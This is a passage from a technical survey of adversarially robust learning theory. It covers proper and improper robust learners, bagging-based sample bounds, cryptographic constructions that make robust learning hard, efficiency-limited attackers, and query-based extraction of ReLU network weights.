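A learner that outputs one of the oracle's answers is proper, because every answer belongs to the class. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved that no proper learner can robustly learn certain classes of VC dimension 1.

Suppose 300 inputs are so far apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap. Each hypothesis has one flaw, a point it labels 0, near each of 100 of these inputs, and it labels every other point 1. The class contains one hypothesis for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two hypotheses share a flaw.

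The VC dimension of this class is 1. Two flaws of the same hypothesis always get the same label, and two flaws of different hypotheses never both get 0, so no pair of points can get all four combinations of labels.

Now choose the target at random, and let D be uniform over the 200 inputs near which the target has no flaw, all with label 1. A learner with 100 examples sees at most 100 of these inputs. It has to output a hypothesis with flaws near 100 of the 300 inputs. It can avoid placing flaws near the inputs it has seen, but at least half of the remaining inputs also belong to D, and the learner has no information about which ones. On average, at least 50 of its flaws are therefore near inputs that D produces. Since these are at least 50 of D's 200 equally likely inputs, the learner's expected robust risk is at least 25%.

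More examples would solve this particular problem, so Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such families, one for each sample size. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

An improper learner can easily avoid this problem by taking a majority vote among three different hypotheses from the same family. No two share a flaw, so the vote assigns the label 1 to every point near the 300 inputs and has no robust errors.

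### The first improper learner

Montasser and colleagues also showed that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension d, whatever the perturbation set. Their learner calls the oracle on every subset of about d training examples. It uses boosting to combine the resulting hypotheses into a vote that is right on every perturbation of every training example, then reduces this vote to about d* hypotheses. The final predictor depends on only about d · d* examples, so the others can serve as a test set, as in the analysis of CycleRobust.

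Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes d · d*/ε examples, which can be exponential in d because d* can be. For d = 10, it can take about 2,000 times as many examples as ordinary learning needs. The number of oracle calls is on the order of m^d for m examples, or about a billion when d = 3 and m = 1,000.

### Bagging

In August 2026 Montasser removed the factor d* from the number of examples with a much simpler learner. It uses *bagging*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996:

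1. Pick a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, and keep only the first t examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random, with replacement.
3. Call the robust training oracle on the resample.
4. Repeat this a constant times d* + log(1/δ) times and output the majority vote of the hypotheses.

If some hypothesis in the class is fully robust, then with probability at least 1 − δ the vote has robust risk at most

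C · (d + log(1/δ)) / m

for a constant C.

The proof uses the fact that a vote is harder to attack than a single hypothesis. The attacker must find one perturbation that at least half of the hypotheses get wrong, rather than just one hypothesis.

Write f_S for the oracle's answer on a random sample S of m examples. For each input x with label y, let φ(x) be the perturbation that the largest share of these answers get wrong:

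φ(x) = the z in U(x) that maximises Pr_S [ f_S(z) ≠ y ]

This choice depends on the whole distribution of samples but not on any particular S. We can therefore replace every input x by φ(x) and treat the result as an ordinary learning problem, whose VC dimension is still at most d. Each f_S is right on every perturbation of the examples in S, so it still fits S after the replacement. Ordinary PAC learning theory then implies that f_S is wrong on a fraction of about d/m of the replaced inputs, on average over S. So at most a fraction of about 2d/m of inputs have a perturbation that half of the answers get wrong.

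This argument doesn't work for a single hypothesis, because the worst perturbation then depends on S, and the replaced problem would be different for each sample.

A real learner has only one sample, so it uses resamples. To estimate how the vote does on new data, Montasser leaves out one example and checks whether a vote trained on the rest is robust on it. Suppose this vote is wrong at some perturbation z of the missing example. Then at least half of the hypotheses trained without the example are wrong at z. If we draw m − 1 times from all m examples, the resample misses this example with probability at least 1/e, about 37%, so at least 18% of all hypotheses from such resamples are wrong at z. By the argument with φ, applied to the uniform distribution over the sample, at most a constant times d of the m examples can have such a perturbation. A new test example is like one that the learner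 left out, so the expected robust risk is of order d/m. The random choice of t in step 1 turns this bound on the average into one that holds with high probability.

The dual VC dimension, d*, matters only in the final step. A vote over all possible resamples would take far too many solver calls, so the learner uses a random selection of resamples. The vote shares in this selection must be close to those in the full vote at every point an attacker might choose, and about d* hypotheses are enough to ensure this for all points at once. The calls don't depend on one another, so the learner can make them in parallel, while boosting has to make them in sequence.

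### The optimal number of examples

In September 2026 Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same sample size in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. In their version, *binomial bagging*, each subsample includes each example with probability ½. They prove the bound by counting subsets.

Suppose the vote would fail on each of q training examples if the learner left that example out. For each such example i, let z_i be a perturbation that the vote without i gets wrong. At least half of the subsets without example i, and so at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets, give a hypothesis that is wrong at z_i. On average, a hypothesis is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of these points, so at least one subset in 16 gives a hypothesis wrong on at least q/5 of them.

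A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, if q is at least d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16 · (eq/d)^d) subsets. But a hypothesis can be wrong at z_i only if its subset leaves out example i, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets leave out the same q/5 examples. Together these give

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d.

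The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q is at most 60d. For d = 3, that limit is 180 examples, however large the sample. With a sample of 18,000, the expected robust risk is at most 1%.

Voting over all 2^m subsets is impractical, but Hanneke and Shaeiri also give a version that samples the subsets. The table compares the three learners when some hypothesis is fully robust, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ.

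| Learner | Examples | Oracle calls | Calls for d = 3, d* = 15, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting (2019) | d · d*/ε | m^d | 1,000,000,000 |
| Montasser's bagging | d/ε | d* | 15 |
| Binomial bagging with sampled subsets | d/ε | m · d* | 15,000 |

Hanneke and Shaeiri also found the optimal rate for agnostic learning, where even the best hypothesis in the class has some robust risk R*. A simple majority vote is too crude here, because it ignores how close the vote was. Their learner instead records the share of hypotheses that output 1, and uses separate data to choose the share above which it predicts 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust risk is at most

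R* + C · ( √( R* · (d + log(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m ).

Getting within ε of R* therefore takes at most about (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, and fewer if R* is small. Suppose d + log(1/δ) is 10 and m is 100,000. If we ignore the constant C, the excess risk is about 0.1 percentage points when R* is 1%, but 0.7 when R* is 50%. Montasser also extends bagging to the agnostic setting, but with extra logarithmic factors.

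Binomial bagging also gives a proper learner for some classes. The *projection number* k of a class is the smallest integer, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of hypotheses, the class contains one that agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. If k is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri can replace the vote with such a hypothesis, and their learner needs about (k · d · log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The class on which proper learners fail has an infinite projection number because, among many hypotheses from one family, at most one dissents at any point near that family's inputs, but no hypothesis in the class agrees with the majority at all of these points.

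### What "no additional statistical cost" means

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness makes learning no harder statistically, by which they mean only that it does not increase the number of examples needed in the worst case over distributions.

For a particular distribution, robust learning can still take many more examples than ordinary learning. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues studied data from two spherical Gaussian distributions in n dimensions, where ordinary learning takes a constant number of examples and robust learning takes at least about √n / log n. This is consistent with the new bounds, because the VC dimension of classes such as halfspaces grows with n, and so does the worst-case number of examples for ordinary learning.

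Some robust problems, however, are much easier than the VC dimension suggests. For example, if the class contains all functions on an infinite set and the attacker can turn any input into any other, only the two constant functions can be robust. If one of them fits the data, a single example is enough to identify it, even though the class has infinite VC dimension.

The result also does not limit how high the best hypothesis's robust risk can be. If a class contains a hypothesis with 1% ordinary error, but the lowest robust risk in the class is 40%, the learner is guaranteed only a robust risk close to 40%. The learner must also know the perturbation set, since learning from an attack oracle alone requires a finite Littlestone dimension.

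Making few oracle calls doesn't guarantee a short computing time, because each call may take very long. Montasser notes that if an exact solver is efficient for some class and perturbation set, and d* isn't too large, bagging makes robust learning efficient too.

### Why fewer than d* calls can fail

Ordinary PAC learning needs very few calls to a training oracle. Montasser cites recent work showing that a majority vote among three independently trained hypotheses achieves the optimal sample size. Robust learning can need many more calls. For every d and every number of examples m, Montasser constructs classes of VC dimension d with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. Any learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls, even a randomised or improper one, fails on one of these classes. For some distribution, its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, although some hypothesis in the class has zero robust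 risk.

For d = 3, d* is 15, so the learner may make 14 calls. Each point in the construction has a hidden description (b, J), where b is a label and J is a set of at most seven hypotheses. The hypotheses in J give the point the label 1 − b, and all others give it b. The points come in many blocks. Each block contains one point for every possible description, in an order shuffled separately for each block.

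One hypothesis is the target. Each example has a random block, a random label y and a random set A of hypotheses. A excludes the target and includes each other hypothesis with probability 14,999/15,000. Within the block, the attacker can move the input to any point with description (y, J), where J is a subset of A. A hypothesis therefore has a robust error on this example exactly when it is in A.

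Two things stay hidden from the learner, and the first is the target hypothesis. Any other hypothesis has only a (1/15,000)^m chance of fitting all m examples, but the class has 15,000^(m+1) members, so about 15,000 still fit. Each is equally likely to be the target, so 14 solver calls have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning it.

The learner can still combine the 14 hypotheses in any way it likes. Divide them into two groups of seven, Q₁ and Q₂, and look at two points in a block that did not appear in the training data:

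| Description of the point | Label from hypotheses in Q₁ | Label from hypotheses in Q₂ | Label from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, Q₁) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, Q₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All 14 hypotheses treat the two points alike, but the target gives them different labels. The second piece of hidden information is which point is first and which is second. The attacker uses the first point if the correct label is 1 and the second if it is 0. The label can be 0 or 1 and the points can be in either order, which gives four equally likely cases. Whatever the learner predicts for the two points, it is wrong in two of them. Its expected robust risk is therefore close to one half, and Montasser's exact calculation gives more than 0.49.

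With 15 hypotheses this argument breaks down, because one group would have to contain eight and J can contain only seven.

The oracle's answers could also reveal the order of the points if its tie-breaking depends on that order. But 14 answers carry limited information, and the construction has so many blocks that the answers reveal almost nothing about a typical block.

In other problems, the oracle's tie-breaking and the learner's use of randomness can greatly change the number of calls. Li (2026), in *An Exponential Deterministic—Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds*, studied ordinary online learning of thresholds on T points whose order the learner doesn't know. If the oracle always returns the smallest set of 1s that fits, a deterministic learner's mistakes and calls can add up to about T, while a randomised learner needs only about log T of each. If the oracle returns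 a threshold in the middle of the possible range, a deterministic learner also needs only about log T.

Montasser's lower bound applies only when perturbation sets grow with the number of examples. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved in 2022 that if every set has at most k points, a single call is enough, with about d · log(k)/ε examples. For strings of 100 bits and a budget of five flips, k is about 79 million and its natural logarithm is 18. Apart from constants and other logarithmic factors, a learner that makes only one call would therefore need about 18 times as many examples as one that uses bagging. For many natural classes, such as halfspaces, d* is also modest.

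### Using an ordinary learner instead

Many systems already have a good training algorithm that ignores attacks. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) showed how to build a robust learner from any such algorithm if its possible outputs have finite VC dimension and some hypothesis in the class is fully robust.

The method adds every perturbation of every training example to the data, with the original label. It then calls the ordinary learner on a random selection of these points, lowers the weight of those that the resulting hypothesis gets right, and repeats. If |U| is the largest number of perturbations of any input, a majority vote after about log(m · |U|) rounds is right on all of them. This vote does the work of the robust training oracle. A second, outer layer of boosting combines several such votes into a predictor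 that is also robust on new data. The total number of calls is of order

(log m + log |U|)² + log(1/δ).

With 10,000 strings of 100 bits and five flips, the enlarged dataset has about 800 billion points, but the first term is only about 750, ignoring constants. The required number of training examples does not depend on |U|.

The number of calls does have to grow with |U|. Montasser and colleagues prove that for some perturbation sets, at least

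log |U| / log(2/ε)

calls are necessary. In their proof, the ordinary learner satisfies its PAC guarantee while revealing as little as possible. Its first hypothesis is wrong on a fraction ε/2 of each perturbation set, and each later one still gets a fraction ε/2 of the previous errors wrong. With sets of 79 million points and ε = 5%, about 31 wrong points remain in each set after four calls. One is enough for an attacker, so the learner needs at least five calls.

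Bagging can replace the outer layer of boosting because it needs only a procedure that does the same job as the robust training oracle. For a fixed class, the number of calls then grows with log |U| instead of (log |U|)². But the inner layer still keeps a weight for every perturbation, so its running time grows with |U| itself. Under cryptographic assumptions, no reduction of this kind can be efficient in general, because some tasks have an efficient ordinary learner but no efficient robust one.

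## Can robust learning stay intractable when ordinary learning is easy and labels can be queried?

A task can be easy to learn but hard to learn robustly if every input contains an easy clue to its label. An ordinary learner can rely on the clue, but an attacker can erase it. The label can then be worked out from the rest of the input only by solving a computationally hard problem. Researchers began building such tasks in 2018 to explain why neural networks are so easy to attack. These tasks use constant-in-the-ball robustness, which requires a classifier to give every perturbed version of an input the original input's correct label.

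### Four explanations for adversarial examples

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known learning algorithm produces vulnerable classifiers:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding a robust classifier takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding the classifier takes too much computation.
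4. An efficient algorithm exists, but nobody has discovered it yet.

In 2018 the best defence was right on fewer than half of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when an attacker could make very small changes. Without attacks, the best classifiers were right on more than 95%. Robust classifiers for photographs seem to exist, since people recognise photographs despite small changes. A shortage of data is also unlikely to explain the gap, because if one of N known candidates is robust, a learner with unlimited computing power needs only about log N examples to find one that is nearly as good. The remaining explanations are that robust learning requires too much computation or that nobody has yet found the right algorithm.

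To show that computation alone can make robust learning hard, Bubeck and colleagues start with two distributions on the real line that have the same low-order moments. For example, suppose A is −1 or 1 with probability ½ each, and B is 0 with probability ⅔ and −√3 or √3 with probability ⅙ each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian, yet every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B. The actual construction matches many more moments and blurs the values slightly.

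The task hides these distributions in a d-dimensional space. The coordinates along k fixed, secret directions come from A for one class and from B for the other. All other directions contain Gaussian noise. A classifier that uses the secret directions can check whether most of the k coordinates are close to values of A or of B, and small perturbations don't change the answer.

A statistical-query learner receives only averages, and both classes look Gaussian along almost any direction other than the secret ones. There are exponentially many possible sets of secret directions, all nearly perpendicular to one another, and each query rules out only a tiny fraction of them. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise. With unlimited computing power, about d random examples would be enough.

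So far the task is hard for ordinary learners too. Bubeck and colleagues make the ordinary task easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but an attacker who can move inputs by more than ρ can erase the difference in that coordinate.

This result covers only statistical-query algorithms, but Bubeck and colleagues believed the task to be hard for all efficient algorithms. The only problems they knew of where other algorithms do much better than statistical-query ones involve linear equations over finite fields, and their task uses real numbers.

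### Tasks based on cryptography

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction to statistical queries with a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random to any efficient algorithm. Suppose one class consists of 200-bit outputs from 100-bit seeds, and the other of uniformly random 200-bit strings. Only about 0.14% of all strings are within 20 bit flips of an output. A classifier that checks whether an input is within 10 flips of an output therefore withstands 10 flips on almost all inputs. But no efficient algorithm can tell the classes apart, even without an attack. This adds to the original list the possibility that a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run.

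To get a classifier that is quick to run but hard to find, Bubeck and colleagues use the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, whose secret key is a pair of primes with product N. The generator turns its seed into a square modulo N, then repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and outputs whether each root is odd. With N = 77 and the starting value 4, the roots are 9, 25 and 16, so the output is 1, 1, 0. Anyone who knows the primes can recompute the roots and check the output. If recognising squares modulo N is hard, the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the primes, even if they know the seed. One class contains seeds followed by their outputs, and the other contains random strings. An extra bit again reveals the label.

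Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) point out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that the key in this construction helps to check an intact string, but nobody knows how to use it efficiently on a string with many errors. A classifier can try every possible correction, but for a 1,000-bit string there are about 167 million candidates with three flips and more than 10²³ with ten. The known classifier is therefore efficient only against a constant number of flips.

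Degwekar and colleagues avoid the problem with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can recover a message after some bits have changed. An input with label b has the form

( b, Encode( x, F_k(x) ⊕ b ) ),

where F_k is a pseudorandom function and x is random. An ordinary learner reads the first bit. If the attacker sets this bit to 0, the learner has to predict F_k(x). Someone with the key k can decode x and the masked bit, compute F_k(x), and recover b, even if the attacker has flipped an eighth of the bits in the codeword. The only assumption is that one-way functions exist.

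Another task, based on noisy parities, needs no added label bit. One class is a code, the strings that satisfy a secret set of parity checks, and the other is the same strings with every bit inverted. An ordinary learner can find the code by Gaussian elimination and can generate new examples of both classes. The attacker then flips a few random bits. The checks that the learner finds typically include about half of all bits, so these flips make the check results almost random.

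The efficient robust classifier uses secret parity checks that each involve few bits. Suppose inputs have 28,800 bits and there are 3,600 checks, each on 19 bits, with no bit in more than 19 checks. Strings in the first class pass every check, so an attacker who flips 60 bits can make at most 60 · 19 = 1,140 checks fail. Strings in the second class are first-class strings with every bit inverted. They fail every check because 19 is odd, and at least 2,460 checks still fail after the same attack. The classifier can therefore distinguish the classes by counting failures. Degwekar and colleagues prove that no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance on attacked inputs if parities with a noise rate of order 1/√n are hard to learn.

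| Task | Robust classifier | Ordinary learning | Learners covered by the hardness proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret directions | exists, and is efficient for someone who knows the directions | easy with a linear classifier | statistical-query algorithms |
| Blum–Blum–Shub | exists, but the known efficient one tolerates only a constant number of flips | easy with the label bit | efficient learners with random examples |
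| Pseudorandom function and code | exists, and is efficient with the key | easy with the label bit | efficient learners with random examples |
| Noisy parities | exists, and is efficient with the secret checks | easy with Gaussian elimination | efficient learners with random examples |

None of these proofs covers label queries. The argument for noisy parities does not extend directly to label queries, because labelling a string that contains errors requires the secret checks, which an algorithm meant to break the assumption doesn't have.

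### A task that stays hard with label queries

In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues published a simpler construction that turns any class that is hard to PAC learn into a task that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. They note that if the original class stays hard when the learner can query labels (membership queries), so does robust learning on the new task. Pseudorandom functions stay hard in this way, and the argument can be written out in full for 128-bit strings.

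Let F be a pseudorandom function with a secret 128-bit key. Each input is built from a random 128-bit string u by writing every bit seven times and appending F(u), which gives 7 · 128 + 1 = 897 bits. The target ignores the last bit, takes the majority in each block of seven to recover u, and outputs F(u). The attacker may flip three bits.

An ordinary learner can output the last bit and make no errors, but flipping that bit makes it wrong on every input. The target is perfectly robust, because changing the majority in a block takes four flips. Its label is therefore constant throughout each ball around the data, and the two definitions of robustness coincide. The amount of data is not the obstacle either, because with a 128-bit key and unlimited computing time, about 9,300 random examples are enough for a robust risk of 1% with 99% confidence, as in ordinary learning.

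Suppose an efficient learner R can use label queries to reach this robust risk with this confidence. The following test T uses R to distinguish F from a random function. T can query a function g, which is either F or a random function.

1. When R requests a random example, T draws a random u and queries g(u). It writes each bit of u seven times, adds g(u), and gives R the result with label g(u).
2. When R queries the label of any 897-bit string, T takes the majority in each block, ignores the last bit, and returns g of the resulting 128-bit string.
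3. When R outputs a hypothesis h, T draws a fresh string u* and writes each bit seven times, but adds a coin flip instead of g(u*). T outputs 1 if h predicts g(u*) on this string, and 0 otherwise.

If g is F, the string in step 3 differs from a genuine input in at most one bit. A hypothesis that is robust on that input must predict F(u*) regardless of the coin flip, so T outputs 1 with probability at least 98%. The coin flip is necessary because a hypothesis that copies the last bit would pass the test if T put the correct label in that bit.

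If g is random, h predicts the label of a fresh string no better than chance, as in Valiant's argument. T therefore distinguishes F from a random function with an advantage of about 48 percentage points, which contradicts the assumption that F is pseudorandom.

Every 897-bit string decodes to some u, so T can answer any label query with a single query to g. The learner may therefore query strings at any distance from the data.

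T can also simulate a perfect attack oracle. About 120 million strings lie within three flips of each genuine input, all with the same correct label. T can run the learner's current hypothesis on each and return one that it gets wrong. With the limit fixed at three flips, the number of strings grows polynomially with the length of u, so T remains efficient. The Littlestone dimension of the class is at most 128, so 128 counterexamples would suffice for a learner with unlimited computing power. An efficient learner can't use them, because computing the next hypothesis is as hard as breaking F. A robust training oracle would solve the problem in one call, so no efficient algorithm can replace that oracle for this class.

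Label queries can make robust learning tractable when the original class is easier, as with finite automata. If F is an unknown automaton instead of a pseudorandom function, robust learning from random examples is still as hard as ordinary learning of automata, and an efficient algorithm for that would break RSA. But a learner with label queries can run L* on the original strings by querying their seven-copy versions, using random examples in place of equivalence queries. To make predictions that are robust to three flips, it takes the majority in each block and then applies the learned automaton.

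Three flips are a small part of 897 bits, but the argument doesn't depend on the number of copies. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that better codes need far fewer redundant bits. For a 128-bit string, about 150 bits are enough to correct three errors. Degwekar and colleagues use a code that tolerates errors in a constant fraction of the bits.

### Are these tasks too artificial?

In the seven-copy task, the input distribution has to depend on the target, because one input bit always equals the label. A general-purpose learner must handle such distributions, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them in photographs. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their explanation is whether the hardness holds for natural distributions. They also note that researchers disagree about what a natural distribution of images looks like.

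Degwekar and colleagues argue for optimism with what they call a "win-win" result. If a robust classifier exists for some task, but a single efficient attack makes the inputs hard for every efficient learner to classify, then one-way functions exist. After the attack is applied to inputs from both classes, the robust classifier can still tell the two groups apart, so they are very different statistically, but no efficient learner can distinguish them. By a standard theorem, such a pair of distributions yields a one-way function. If an efficient learner can also generate fresh examples of both classes, the task comes close to public-key encryption. The sender attacks an example from the class that represents the message bit, and the robust classifier decrypts it.

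Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying images produced cryptography in this way, so they suggest that efficient robust learners exist for natural tasks but have not been found yet. This is an intuition about natural tasks and does not follow from the theorem, since most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist. The theorem also requires one attack that works against every learner. Real attacks usually depend on the classifier, and Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against such attacks also implies one-way functions.

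Recent algorithms give more direct evidence for some natural classes. With Gaussian data in any number of dimensions, at most about 0.8% of inputs are within distance 0.01 of a halfspace's boundary, so a halfspace is robust on most inputs. But the best ordinary agnostic learner outputs the sign of a polynomial, which can be much less robust. For example, the sign of x₁ · x₂ · … · x₁₀₀ changes whenever one coordinate crosses zero, and about 55% of inputs have at least one coordinate within 0.01 of zero.

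The 2025 learner in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* avoids this fragility. It fits a polynomial under constraints on how often random perturbations change the output, then corrects any point whose label disagrees with most of its surroundings. In d dimensions, its running time is d^(Õ(1/ε²)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors, which essentially matches that of the best ordinary learner. The correction step doesn't work for all classes. If the positive region is a very thin band between two parallel halfspaces, almost every point in it has a label that disagrees with most of its surroundings, so the correction erases the band.

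*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) extended the result to every class whose functions have small boundaries. A boundary is small if, for some number K, an input lies within distance r of it with probability at most Kr for every r. K is a constant for halfspaces and balls, of order √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces, and of order d^(1/4) for convex sets.

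Their algorithm would ideally compute the highest and lowest values of a polynomial in the ball around each input, but this is NP-hard in general. It instead fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one additional variable, a, that represents distance. The main constraint is

|∇ₓQ(x, a)| ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a.

It means that moving x by some distance can raise Q by no more than increasing a by the same distance. If the constraint holds everywhere, then for every perturbation z of length at most r,

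Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(x + z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r).

The algorithm can therefore limit the effect of attacks without searching for them, by keeping Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) small on average. It enforces this constraint only approximately and then smooths the polynomial.

The resulting classifier has error within ε of the best function with boundary ratio K, and at most a constant times Kr of inputs are within distance r of its boundary. When Kr is at most of order ε, the running time is

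d^(Õ(K²/ε²)),

which matches the known lower bound for statistical-query algorithms that learn these functions without any robustness requirement. For larger r, the exponent can grow to K²/ε⁴. Lange and colleagues thus show that robustness adds little to the cost of learning these classes when perturbations are small.

With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the formula already gives about 10³⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) discusses computational barriers that adversarial label noise creates even for halfspaces with Gaussian data. Those barriers affect ordinary learning and don't involve perturbed test inputs.

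Gaussian data also rule out the trick behind the hard tasks, because the coordinates are independent and none can repeat a label that the others determine. Lange and colleagues extend their result to some other smooth distributions, but only under an additional assumption about polynomial approximation. For photographs, it is still unknown whether there is a computational barrier or an algorithm that no one has found yet.

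### Attackers with limited computing power

Computational hardness can also protect a classifier. Exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball robustness both count every misclassified point within reach, including points that no efficient attacker could find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) counts only attacks that a polynomial-time algorithm can carry out. This restriction makes no difference in the seven-copy task, because setting the last bit at random requires almost no computation.

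Garg and colleagues show that limiting the attacker to efficient computation can make a large difference in other settings. They take any vulnerable classifier h and add a digital signature to each input x, together with the public key for checking it. The new classifier outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and reports tampering otherwise. An attacker who changes x needs a valid signature on the new string, and no efficient attacker can forge one.

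The attacker could instead replace the public key with one of its own and sign the altered input itself. The construction prevents this by storing the key in an error-correcting code, so replacing it takes many flips. Suppose the code tolerates 10,000 flips, signatures have 512 bits, and five flips are enough to fool h. An attacker with unlimited time can change those five bits and search for a matching signature, so it needs at most 517 flips. An efficient attacker fails even with 10,000 flips, except on inputs that h already misclassifies.

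Garg and colleagues design a task for classifiers that must always output a label and so can't report tampering. The label is 1 exactly when the input contains a valid signature on an encoded message. Inputs with label 1 contain many copies of the signature, so an attacker can't destroy them all within its budget. The attacker would have to forge a signature to change a label from 0 to 1. Efficient attackers therefore almost never succeed, while an attacker with unlimited time succeeds on half of all inputs.

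Both uses of hardness can occur in the same task. When Garg and colleagues add signatures to a problem that is hard to learn robustly, every efficient learner still produces a classifier that an unlimited attacker can defeat, but the task also has a classifier that no efficient attacker can defeat.

Garg and colleagues prove that this protection requires some problems in NP to be hard on average. Their proof applies when an efficient program can generate the data and computationally unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones. But such hardness doesn't always prevent efficient attacks. Garg and colleagues cite work by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showing that when input bits are independent, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small fraction of the bits.

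It is also an open question whether natural tasks such as image classification can benefit. In these constructions, whoever generates the data signs it, but a street sign photographed by a car has no signature to check.

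## Which neural networks can be recovered from their answers?

The hard tasks in the last section contain a cryptographic key or a signature. Nobody designs the weights of an ordinary neural network to resist queries, but companies often keep them secret while letting anyone query the network. Reconstructing a network from its answers is called *model extraction*. Extracting the simplest networks takes only about as many queries as they have weights.

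### Where a network bends

Most of this research concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, subtracts a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In symbols, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). A network with one hidden layer of k neurons computes

F(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x − bᵢ),

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias of neuron i, and sᵢ is its output weight. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next.

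As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output changes at a constant rate when the input moves along a straight line. When a neuron switches, the rate changes and the graph bends. Take the network

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ − 2)

and move along the line x₂ = 0. At each point, the learner can measure how fast the output changes in both directions:

| Part of the line | Rate of change in x₁ | Rate of change in x₂ |
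|---|---|---|
| x₁ below ½ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ between ½ and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ above 2 | 1 | 4 |

At x₁ = ½ the rates change by 2 and 1, which are the first neuron's weights. At x₁ = 2 they change by −1 and 3, which are the second neuron's weights multiplied by its output weight, −1. Multiplying each neuron's weight on x₁ by the position of its bend gives its bias, which is 2 · ½ = 1 for the first neuron and 1 · 2 = 2 for the second. With d inputs, measuring all the rates at one point takes d + 1 queries. A binary search, which compares the rates at the ends and the middle of an interval, can usually find the bends.

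A bend doesn't show on which side the neuron is active, because ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) bend at the same place and by the same amount. Some earlier methods tried every combination of sides, which is 2^k for k neurons. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, avoid this search with the identity

t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

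Choosing the wrong side changes the function only by a linear term, so the algorithm can pick either side for each neuron and correct the whole copy with one linear term at the end. The copy then equals the target on every input, although its weights may differ. Some ambiguity in the weights is unavoidable, since doubling a neuron's weights and bias while halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged.

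### Exact copies and copies that are right on average

For one hidden layer of d₁ neurons, Daniely and Granot need on the order of

d₁ · d + d₁ · log(1/δ)

queries, where δ measures how clearly the bends are separated. With 784 inputs, 128 neurons and log(1/δ) = 50, this is about 107,000 queries, ignoring constants, for a network with about 100,600 parameters. The network must be in *general position*, which rules out coincidences such as two bends at the same point. Almost all networks satisfy this condition, and adding tiny random changes to the weights is enough to make the running time polynomial with high probability.

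Their method also works for many networks with two hidden layers, which they call three-layer networks because they count the output layer. In the input space, a first-layer neuron switches along a flat surface, while a second-layer neuron switches along a surface that can bend where first-layer neurons switch. The algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of neuron and recovers the first layer before the second. It then chooses inputs that produce specific first-layer outputs, so it can query the second layer almost directly. This requires the first layer to have no more neurons than the network has inputs. Any change in a first-layer neuron's output must also affect the final output, which is true of most networks whose second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

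Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, need no such conditions for one hidden layer, but they recover only the network's average behaviour. Their copy F′ satisfies

E [ (F(x) − F′(x))² ] ≤ ε

for Gaussian inputs. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of inputs and neurons, 1/ε, and bounds on the weights and biases.

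An exact copy is out of reach in this generality because three neurons can form a narrow bump:

ReLU(x − a) − 2 · ReLU(x − a − δ/2) + ReLU(x − a − δ)

Here δ is the width of the bump. The function rises from 0 at a to a peak of δ/2, returns to 0 at a + δ, and is 0 everywhere else. Binary search fails because the rate of change is 0 at both ends of the interval and almost always 0 in the middle too. If a lies between 0 and 1 and δ is one millionth, the learner may need about a million queries to find the bump, as in the search for a single positive string. But a copy without the bump has an average squared error of at most about δ³/30, so it easily meets the guarantee.

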